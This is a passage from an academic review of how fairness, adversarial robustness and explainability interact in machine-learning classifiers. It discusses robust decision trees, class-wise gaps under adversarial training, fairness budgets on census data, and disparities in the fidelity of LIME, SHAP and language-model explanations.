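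A large set of accurate models may not include a fair one. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes a way to search such sets for interpretable models with smaller gaps between groups. Lenders could use this method to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The searches found models that were simpler and less discriminatory, but very strict limits on error or size sometimes put a protected group at a disadvantage.

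### Simple models and altered inputs

Readable models are not necessarily robust. For example, a tiny change in the first variable a decision tree tests can send an applicant down a different branch. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) study when a tree can be small, accurate and robust at once.

Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists if cases from different classes are far enough apart. Moshkovitz and colleagues later proved that a decision tree can then classify all the training data correctly, but it may be far too large to read. Suppose each applicant has 20 yes-or-no features and repays exactly when an even number of them are "yes". The classes are as far apart as such data allow, but even 19 of the features together give no information about repayment, so a tree has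 to check all 20. Any tree with 60% accuracy therefore needs more than 100,000 nodes, and each extra feature doubles that number.

A stronger condition guarantees a simpler model. Suppose every feature is scaled from −1 to 1, and reversed if necessary so that higher values favour repayment. Suppose also that some weighted average of the features is at least γ for every repayer and at most −γ for every defaulter. Then some rule of the form "approve if this feature is above this threshold" correctly classifies at least a fraction 1/2 + γ/2 of applicants. To prove this, we can pick a feature with probability equal to its weight, and a threshold uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The chance of approving an applicant is then 1/2 plus half of that applicant's weighted average. The random rule therefore classifies each applicant correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/2, so some particular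 rule must classify at least that fraction of applicants correctly.

The same argument works if some applicants count more than others. An algorithm can therefore add rules one at a time, giving more weight to applicants whom the earlier rules misclassified. The result is a risk score, which gives one point for each condition an applicant meets and approves anyone who meets at least half. The number of conditions needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ², so halving the margin γ roughly quadruples it. This number does not depend on the number of features.

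To make the score robust, Moshkovitz and colleagues use the fact that raising a feature can never reduce an applicant's points. The worst attack therefore lowers every feature of a repayer, or raises every feature of a defaulter, as far as possible. The algorithm trains on records altered in this way. If the score classifies the worst version of a record correctly, it also classifies every milder version correctly. Alterations of γ/2 use half of the margin and leave the other half for learning, so the finished score can withstand changes of up to γ/2 in every feature.

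Data about people often violate the condition. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove 32% of the records in the COMPAS data so that no two people with identical features had different outcomes, and about 35% so that a weighted average could separate the classes. For the FICO credit data, the figures were 21% and 30%. They still tested the algorithm on 13 complete datasets, including these two.

| Data | Nodes in ordinary tree | Accuracy of tree | Conditions in risk score | Accuracy of risk score |
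|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.8 | 67% | 7.6 | 66% |
| Credit (FICO) | 30.6 | 71% | 11.8 | 72% |
| Income | 414.2 | 83% | 6.0 | 81% |
| Spam | 153.9 | 92% | 5.6 | 79% |
| Car evaluations | 59.3 | 97% | 8.7 | 77% |

The risk score lost at most two percentage points on the three datasets about people, where even the large tree made many mistakes. It lost 13 and 20 points on the other two, where the tree was very accurate. This pattern would be expected if noise lets simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones, but five datasets are too few to establish that.

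The risk score was the most robust method, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets. Many of those ties mean little because, when all features are yes-or-no, a tree sets its thresholds halfway between the two values, so every tree withstands changes of the same size.

A bank might also gain robustness by keeping several readable models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which attackers altered inputs to fool the most accurate small tree. Other trees of similar accuracy still classified some of those inputs correctly, so the bank could switch to one of them after an attack. But attackers can prepare for any tree the bank publishes, and each additional tree may reveal more about the people in the training data.

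## Experiments on robust training and fairness

The threshold proofs show that robustness can conflict with equal error rates when a classifier only splits a line at one point. Neural networks have far more complicated decision boundaries, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the same conflict arises. Most of these experiments compare output classes such as cats and cars, while a few compare groups of people.

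### Cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. Every category has the same number of images, so differences in category size cannot explain the results. The table covers the two hardest and two easiest categories.

| Category | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
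|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image, so the network's robust error was 100% in all four categories. Adversarial training protected the hard categories least and reduced their clean accuracy most. It lowered robust error by only 17 points for cats, compared with 66 for cars, and raised clean error by 23.5 points for cats, compared with 4.3 for cars.

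The gap between classes widens less consistently when measured as a ratio. Cats had 6.3 times the clean error of cars after ordinary training and 5.7 times after adversarial training, while the ratio of cats to ships rose from 3.2 to 5.4. Average clean error roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15.5%, and a gap in percentage points tends to grow when all errors grow. Xu and colleagues consider this explanation and answer it with their threshold model, in which the gap widens even though average clean error hardly changes. The CIFAR-10 experiment cannot separate widening caused by the overall rise in error from widening that occurs without it.

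Similar gaps appeared with a larger network, photographs of house numbers, a different limit on the attacker's changes, and randomized smoothing. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one dataset or algorithm.

### How far better training narrows the gap

If a new training method narrows the gap without reducing average accuracy or robustness, at least part of the gap came from the old method rather than from a conflict between the goals.

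Xu and colleagues proposed such a method, Fair Robust Learning. It starts from a robust network and checks each category's errors on held-out images. It then gives more weight to categories with high clean error, and uses larger alterations, up to twice the usual size, when training on categories that are easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, the worst category's robust error fell from 82.7% to 69.5% and average robust error from 56.4% to 52.7%, while average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On the house numbers, all three figures improved. The larger alterations probably explain some of the gain in average robustness. TRADES, another form of adversarial training with no fairness adjustment, reached an average robust error of 49.3% at its stronger setting, but its clean error was 19.6% and its worst category's robust error was 77.6%.

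Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the training labels. A photograph of a cat is normally labelled just "cat". A soft label gives some of the probability to other categories, which weakens the push towards the right answer. They gave sharper labels to hard categories and softer labels to easy ones. Robust accuracy in the two hardest categories rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average robust accuracy rose from 52.1% to 52.4%. At least part of the original gap between categories could therefore be removed without lowering average robustness.

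Their full method uses distillation, in which a small network is trained to match the probabilities that a larger robust network assigns to each image. After each pass through the data, the method sharpens these probabilities for categories where the small network performs poorly and flattens them for the others. The table compares the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard and demanding combination of attacks.

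| Training method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Distillation, no fairness adjustment | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| DAFA, which uses distances between classes | 82.1% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
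| Training that targets the worst class (WAT) | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| Distillation with adjusted labels | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

The two distillation methods are the most informative to compare, because only they learn from a larger network. Adjusting the labels raised the worst category's robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the average by 1.0, with no loss of clean accuracy. With a smaller network, the worst category gained 6.4 points and the average lost 2.0. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, robust accuracy in the worst tenth of categories rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, and the average fell from 26.5% to 25.4%.

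The ranking of the best methods is uncertain because each CIFAR-10 category has only 1,000 test images. The difference between 29.5% and 31.0% is 15 images, about the size of the sampling error in either figure. The improvement from 25.5% to 31.0% is harder to attribute to chance. An attacker can still fool the best of these networks on 69% of images in its worst category.

Other methods change different parts of training. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* penalizes a summary measure of how the network confuses categories with each other, which improved the worst category's robustness even in leading robust networks. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup*, average pairs of images from the same category before training on them. They report that this cut the worst category's robust error on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 3.8%. The starting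 figure is so far below the 82.7% in Xu and colleagues' experiment that the two tests cannot have been equally demanding.

Zhong and Tandon also prove that averaging narrows the gap for linear classifiers when the two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Their theorem covers errors on the averaged data, but the gap also narrows for individual applicants in the earlier loan example, where defaulters' scores centred on −2 and repayers' on 2. Averaging pairs of records reduces the spread of both classes, which moves the most robust threshold from −0.08 to −0.28. The class-wise gap in clean error falls from 12.1 to 8.4 points, while robust error rises only from 14.6% to 14.9%. Averaging does not remove the conflict between fairness and robustness, because with a single score a training method can only choose a threshold.

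### Does more robustness mean more inequality?

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, audited 22 robust networks trained by other researchers. They used each network's confidence in the correct answer to calculate a score for each category. The score is a lower limit on how much an attacker must change an image to fool the network. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. The networks were trained with various methods, so the cause probably lies in the images, since cats and dogs look alike.

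Networks with higher average scores also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest categories. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness, but their figures also support a more favourable reading.

| CIFAR-10 network | Average score | Weakest category | Strongest category | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 3.4 |
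| Highest average | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 2.0 |

The network with the higher average robustness is more robust on its weakest category than the other network is on its strongest. Its robustness is also more equal across categories when measured by ratio. Calling it less fair because the absolute gap between its categories is wider would reward levelling down.

Another problem is that the score depends on how confident a network's outputs are. Two networks had similar accuracy under attack (74.5% and 72.9%), but the first had an average score of 0.11 and a gap of 0.12, while the second had an average score of 0.49 and a gap of 0.43. A more confident network can get a higher score and a wider gap without being harder to fool, so differences in confidence may explain some of the correlation.

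### Fairness penalties on face images

Tran and colleagues instead added a fairness penalty to ordinary training and measured whether the resulting network was easier to attack. The penalty grew with the difference between each group's average loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and the overall average. Their main dataset, UTKFace, contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces. The networks predicted a person's ethnicity, in five categories, or age, in nine bands.

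Stronger penalties narrowed the gaps between groups but raised both clean error and boundary error (correct results that an attacker can reverse). On the ethnicity task, boundary error was up to 9% higher than in a network without the penalty. Tran and colleagues saw the same trend on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, with several network designs, and with a different fairness method that puts more weight on the groups with the largest losses.

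They again attribute the vulnerability to images lying closer to the boundary. Exact distances are hard to calculate for a neural network, so they used the difference between its two highest category probabilities instead. That difference measures confidence, which can fall without the boundary moving, so the attacks are the better evidence.

As in the proof by Tran and colleagues, the network predicts the protected groups themselves, so the experiment measures a class-wise gap even though it uses photographs of people. A bank or employer predicts something other than group membership, such as repayment or job performance. Tran and colleagues call predicting protected characteristics from faces a flawed task that raises ethical concerns, and say they use the dataset only to demonstrate the effect.

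Stronger adversarial training made the network more robust at every penalty level tested, but it also raised error on clean data. A developer can therefore get some robustness and some of the penalty's benefit, but with lower accuracy.

Their proposed remedy is to change how training counts mistakes. Under the usual logistic loss, a mistake three units beyond the boundary counts 2.3 times as much as a mistake one unit beyond it, and under an exponential loss it counts 7.4 times as much. A few extreme mistakes in the worse-served group can therefore pull the boundary towards many images that the network had classified correctly. The ramp loss caps the cost of any mistake at 1:

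ramp loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − m))

where m is the distance from the boundary, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Both mistakes then count the same. Tran and colleagues report that fair networks trained with the ramp loss were less vulnerable than those trained with the usual loss. They describe the conflict as unavoidable, but this result implies that some of the extra vulnerability came from the loss function.

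### Unequal protection for groups of people

A network trained for neither robustness nor fairness can also protect groups unequally. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compares groups by the share of correctly classified people whose result an attacker could not change with a given amount of alteration. In the paper's illustration, two classifiers make no mistakes on the same data. An attacker can change the results of 70% of one group and 30% of the other with the first classifier, but only 30% of each group with the second. An audit of ordinary error rates would not reveal this difference, and choosing the second classifier does not reduce accuracy.

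Nanda and colleagues then tested five widely used networks on five image-classification tasks, two of which used photographs of people. On UTKFace, where the networks predicted age in five bands, predictions for Black people were easier to change than those for others in every network, and predictions for Asian people were harder to change. On the other set of faces, predictions for men and women differed little in this respect. In these two tasks, the networks predicted something other than the protected group, so the results compare groups of people in the way that matters to a bank.

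Both the data and the network contributed to unequal robustness between groups. Predictions for some groups were less robust in every network, while those for others, such as people aged 15 to 25, were more robust in some networks and less robust in others. Networks pretrained on a large general image collection showed unequal robustness after one pass through the face data. A network trained from scratch showed almost no inequality at that stage, when its predictions were close to guesses.

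Age may account for some of the difference between races. The networks were relatively easy to fool on photographs of people aged 40 to 60 and hard to fool on those of children under 15, but the comparison between races did not control for age. If the photographs of one race include a larger share of children, that race will look better protected.

Whether a group appears more or less robust than everyone else also depends on how robustness is measured. Two attacks agreed on this in 94% of comparisons. Randomized smoothing, which estimates a distance within which an attack cannot succeed, agreed with them about 73% of the time on UTKFace but only 54% on CIFAR-100, little better than chance. A penalty for unequal robustness reduced the differences between groups, though Nanda and colleagues recommend designing such remedies for particular applications, with the people affected.

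### A fairness budget for income predictions

Rivas and Frank combined robust training with a limit on the gap between men and women. They used 45,222 US census records from the Adult dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The models did not see a person's sex when making predictions. An attacker could change six numerical features, such as age, education and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but could not change categories such as occupation.

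The experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a fairness budget. The budget limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on altered training records. The five budgets tested, from 0.005 to 0.025, correspond to differences of about 7 to 16 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the algorithm gives more weight to equality if the difference still exceeds the budget. The experiments were repeated three times, with new random splits of the data, for logistic regression and for a neural network with 64 hidden units.

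The table shows averages over the three runs at the middle budget, 0.015. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for high earners and one for everyone else. The parity gap is the difference between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women. A positive number in the last column means the model correctly identifies a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women.

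| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean (points) | Parity gap, attacked (points) | True positive gap, clean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | +12.2 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | +17.3 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
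| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | +8.0 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | +8.7 |
| Neural network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

Adversarial training hardly changed the demographic parity gap on clean data, but it prevented 86% of the gap's growth under attack for logistic regression and 90% for the neural network. Robustness and demographic parity therefore did not conflict here. Robustness may conflict with equal opportunity, however. For logistic regression, adversarial training widened the gap in true positive rates on clean data from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although the gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work by Sooksatra and Rivas, who found that adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds on the same dataset.

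Compared with adversarial training alone, the budget roughly halved the parity gap and reduced balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Under attack, both models were still more accurate than their ordinary versions. Much of the reduction in the gap came from predicting high incomes for fewer men rather than for more women. For logistic regression, the share of men with a high predicted income fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 0.9. For the neural network, the share fell by 6.4 points for men and rose by 1.8 for women.

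This also explains why the gap in true positive rates changed direction. With the budget, logistic regression's true positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women, a 20.3-point shift that exceeded men's original 17.3-point lead. Removing a correct prediction of high income counts the same toward demographic parity as removing a mistaken one.

Stricter budgets made this worse. Under the strictest budget and the strongest attack, logistic regression had a parity gap of only 0.3 points, but it recognized high-earning women 19.9 points more often than high-earning men. Its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary model, so robust training no longer helped. The neural network kept some of the benefit, with a balanced accuracy of 67.0% compared with 62.8% for its ordinary version, but its true positive rate was 22.5 points higher for women than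 for men. No single budget equalized the true positive rates for every model and run. The gap changed direction at different budgets, and in a quarter of the individual series it never changed direction.

The experiment covers one old dataset, one protected attribute with two values and three runs. The attacks do not represent what a person could do to an application, since they can alter even the statistical weight that the census assigns to each record. They also do not represent a change of population, such as moving a model to another hospital. Training could alter the data by only 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the nominal limit, and the final test tried one random starting point per record, so a more thorough attack might do more damage. The attacks were also designed to cause mistakes, not to widen the gap between men and women.

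Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the fairness budget alone, which they acknowledge as an important missing comparison. Men in these data are more likely than women to have high incomes, so demographic parity would reduce the accuracy of a good classifier even without an attack. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 3 to 5 point accuracy loss comes from parity itself and how much, if any, comes from combining it with robustness.

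## Experiments on explanations, fairness and robustness

A bank that trains a neural network to be robust or fair still has to explain its decisions, and post hoc explanations can themselves be unfair or unstable. They may describe the network accurately for men but poorly for women, or change completely when an applicant corrects a trivial mistake on the form.

### How LIME explains a decision

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, describe how LIME fits its linear model around a single applicant. The program makes many copies of the applicant's record, 1,000 in their experiments, and randomly changes the features in each. It runs the complex model on every copy, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If f is the complex model, g the linear one and π(z) the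 weight of copy z, LIME typically looks for the g that minimizes

sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for complexity

The weights in g are the explanation.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity by comparing the two models' outputs. In the simplest version, fidelity is the share of applicants for whom the linear model and the complex model make the same decision. If the decisions match for 900 out of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 90%. Fidelity does not depend on whether applicants repay, so an explanation of a wrong decision can have perfect fidelity.

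### Gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME's explanations of a logistic regression and a neural network on four datasets. Neither model used group membership. The table shows the average gap in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

| Prediction | People | Groups | Gap, logistic regression | Gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 |
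| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was always above 85%, so a bank that checked only the average could have missed large gaps between groups. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average.

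In the income data, explanations were less faithful for men than for women, which may not be what people expect. Fidelity for the worse-served group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the other group's. Both figures can hold only if that group makes up about two-thirds of the people, and men are the larger group in this data.

SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the features so that their contributions add up to it exactly. It had no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, but few people can make sense of 49 contributions, the number in the intensive-care data. When Balagopalan and colleagues allowed fewer features, the gaps grew for both SHAP and LIME. Simplifying decision rules can also reduce equity, but shortening an explanation does not change the decisions. The conflict arises only with short or linear explanations, because a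 model that people can read directly is its own explanation and has no fidelity gap.

Unequal fidelity can mislead an auditor who uses explanations to check a model for bias. Count an explanation's error as +1 if it approves someone the model refuses, −1 if it refuses someone the model approves, and 0 otherwise. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

parity gap in explanations − parity gap in model = average error in Group 1 − average error in Group 0

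where each parity gap is Group 1's approval rate minus Group 0's. Suppose the model approves 50% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 0. The explanations are wrong about 10% of each group, but all the errors are refusals in Group 1 and approvals in Group 0. They then show a 40% approval rate in both groups. Fidelity is an identical 90%, yet a 20-point gap has disappeared.

Explanations can also hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that no post hoc method can certify that a model reasons fairly.

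Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked for gaps between groups in the quality of explanations, including their fidelity, stability and length. They applied six explanation methods to data on German borrowers, students and COMPAS defendants. Of 162 comparisons between sexes or races, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant gap, when chance alone would produce about eight. Each comparison used only five averages per group, so the p-value would be about 0.008 even if every average in one group exceeded every average in the other. No single result would survive a strict correction for 162 tests, and the study could easily have missed small gaps.

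The main test of fidelity adds a little noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranks highest. If the predicted probability changes a lot, the explanation has left out an important feature. The groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 comparisons, seven of which involved neural networks.

Across all aspects of quality, SHAP had significant gaps in 30% of its comparisons in this study, against 11% for LIME. This is compatible with the other study finding no gap for SHAP, because contributions can add up to the right prediction even if the top five leave out much of what influenced it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that established measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Anyone claiming that explanations are equally good for men and women therefore needs to say which measure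 they used.

Some systems show little or no gap in explanations between demographic groups. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) examined networks that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The image regions behind the predictions were highly consistent across groups, even where predictive performance differed. However, the comparison excluded incorrect predictions, which are the cases where doctors most need a faithful explanation.

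### What causes the gaps

Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 20,000 people and varied one possible cause at a time. The table shows the largest gap in LIME's fidelity for a neural network.

| Difference between the groups or defect in the data | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| A feature predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| Training data lack part of one group's range | 4.5 |
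| Training data contain few people from one group | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The first row resembles the earlier example in which two groups needed different cut-offs for the same score. A neural network can learn a complicated boundary that fits both groups' patterns, but LIME's linear model cannot always approximate it. Logistic regression is much easier to approximate, and its gap stayed below one point. However, its accuracy became more unequal between the groups as their patterns diverged. A bank that switched to logistic regression to make its explanations equally faithful for both groups could therefore make worse decisions for one of them.

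Mhasawade and colleagues still found gaps of about 5 to 8 points when they trained models on equal numbers of men and women from the income data.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several other remedies. In one, they retrained LIME's linear model with more weight on the cases it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. In another, they made the bar-exam network itself fairer. When a small decision tree imitated this network, the gap in agreement between racial groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking of students rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. Pushing the network close to demographic parity also made it predict that more than 99% of students would pass. Such nearly constant predictions are easy to imitate but of little use.

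The explanation method can also contribute to the gap. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on five small language models, using seven measures of explanation quality. Some of the data were pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect. Training two models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs did not remove the differences.

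These percentages do not show that gaps are four times as common in text as in the tables that Dai and colleagues studied, because Dhaini and colleagues compared hundreds or thousands of individual texts per run, which makes small differences easier to detect. Gaps were also most frequent when the model's task was to identify gender, where the groups are identical to the output classes, as with the face images. Significant gaps were less common but still frequent when the model predicted reoffending from COMPAS records written out as text.

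### Fairness judgments and decisions

Unequal explanations do harm only if they affect what people do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants, or about one in 300. The estimate uses people's reactions from experiments on a different task.

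Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American online workers to judge a model that predicted reoffending from COMPAS data. Half saw a model trained on the original data, and half saw one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant judged six cases, including two in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. They rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7 after reading one of four kinds of explanation:

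- the weight of each feature in the model
- the share of past defendants with each characteristic who reoffended
- the changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of similar defendants

Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and gave lower fairness ratings to cases in which race decided the prediction. The two kinds of explanation that concern the individual case made the difference between cases clearer than the two that describe the model or data as a whole. Telling participants that a defendant of another race would have received the opposite prediction had the strongest effect, but only on those who already considered using race unfair. The one-third of participants who thought using race was fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair. With about 40 people per kind of explanation, several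 of the smaller differences were only marginally significant.

Better-informed opinions about fairness need not lead to fairer decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people predict occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI recommendation. Explanations changed how fair the recommendations seemed, and perceived fairness was related to how often people followed them. When the explanations highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, people's reliance on the AI reinforced errors that matched gender stereotypes. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant words, but those overrides were no more accurate. The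 explanations therefore changed when people trusted the AI without helping them recognize its mistakes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on AI-assisted decisions. It reports that explanations have often failed to help people judge when to rely on AI, and in many studies made that judgement worse.

More direct information about bias may work slightly better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants making parole decisions saw explanations designed to draw attention to racial bias in the AI's recommendations. The explanations slightly improved decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation because it comes from a machine.

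### Robust training and unstable explanations

For images, adversarial robustness and explainability often support each other, although Vassilev gives them as an example of goals that conflict. A common explanation marks the pixels where a small change would affect the network's output most. The marked pixels often look like scattered noise for an ordinary network, but they tend to follow the outlines of objects for an adversarially trained one, because training has made it less sensitive to tiny changes that people cannot see. The clearer picture is not necessarily a more faithful explanation, because a noisy one may accurately describe a network that relies on patterns invisible to people.

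The benefit is less clear for data such as loan records. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the worst attack shifts a linear model's weighted sum by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

where the w's are the feature weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights and may drop weak features altogether, which shortens the explanation. But the remaining features need not make more sense. As Moayeri and colleagues showed, adversarial training against an attacker with a limited total change can make a linear regression rely more on misleading features. A faithful explanation of such a model might give an applicant's district more prominence than before.

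A robust decision can also have an unstable explanation. Suppose a model scores applicants separately on income and savings, and approves anyone whose higher score is above 1. An applicant scores 2.01 for income and 2.00 for savings. An explanation method based on how much a small change in each score would affect the higher of the two attributes the approval entirely to income. If the savings score rises to 2.02, the same method attributes it entirely to savings. Yet the decision is robust, because both scores would have to fall by about half to reverse it.

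LIME would be more stable here because it uses points from a whole neighbourhood. With widely scattered copies, it would give the two scores about equal weight in both cases, but it would no longer show which score determined the result for this applicant.

Dai and colleagues measure instability by adding noise to a record and calculating how much the explanation changes on average. They cite earlier observations that explanations can be unstable even when the model is stable. In their own tests, stability differed significantly between groups in five of 36 comparisons, four of them for neural networks. Dhaini and colleagues found such differences more often. On the COMPAS texts, 45% of runs had a gap between men and women of at least 0.2 standard deviations, although the largest language model had no significant gap in any run. Where such a gap exists, a trivial correction to an application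 is more likely to change the reason given for the decision for people in one group than in the other.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected its answer. To test whether its explanations leave out social bias, researchers can ask the same question twice, changing only a group cue, such as the patient's race in a medical history. If the answer changes consistently, the cue caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

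*MedQA-MM* (2026) applies the first half of this test to medical questions. In one case, adding a racial or ethnic description to the history of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness changed GPT-5.4 mini's diagnosis. The paper's examples were chosen because they were striking, so they do not show how often this happens.

The result can also depend on how the prompt indicates a person's group, for instance by using a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues across three tasks and three models. A single cue indicated a different direction of bias from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

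Other methods examine the reasoning itself. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), on gender bias, has a label for answers that contradict the reasoning before them. A cue that the reasoning omits is harder to detect, because the rest of the reasoning can be consistent with the answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to justify both its decision and the opposite one, then measures how much the two texts differ for each demographic group. However, a model that can write fluent justifications for either decision will score well even if neither text reflects how it reached its decision.

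Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, avoided this problem by having language models explain decisions whose basis was already known. They trained classifiers without protected attributes on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then wrote explanations based on each person's record and the three most important features according to SHAP. The researchers also hid the protected attributes or swapped one of them, for example by labelling a woman as a man, and compared the results.

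| Language model | Correct about whether a feature helped or hurt | Share of protected attributes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 2.2% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 2.2% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 1.1% |

The classifiers had made the decisions without the protected attributes, so these mention rates do not measure how often a language model conceals a cue that changed its own answer. Outside the student data, 45 of 46 mentions correctly stated that the attribute had played no role.

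Some mentions were false, however. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of explanations for students in poor health, compared with 1.8% for others. Nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome, although the classifier was never given that information. Counting mentions is therefore not enough to test whether an explanation is accurate.

Accuracy also differed between groups, but only in the three less accurate models. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience made a favourable decision more likely, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Because women were twice as likely as men to have this much experience (53% against 26%), the model was right about the direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. This gap came from differences in the employees' records rather than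 from their group labels. A similar gap between age groups hardly changed when the researchers labelled young employees as older.

Some inequalities occurred even with a more accurate language model. Of the explanations Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for non-white law school applicants, 38% stated that attributes such as race had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. Labelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room for the applicant's record. On average, explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it was not.

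Hiding protected attributes solved that problem, but in the Saudi data GPT-4o mini then more often replaced an employee's real details with invented ones that seemed to fit the decision. The details it gave about women were correct 95.6% of the time when it was given the protected attributes, but only 84.2% of the time when Van den Bulck and colleagues withheld them.

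## Comparisons across many datasets and methods

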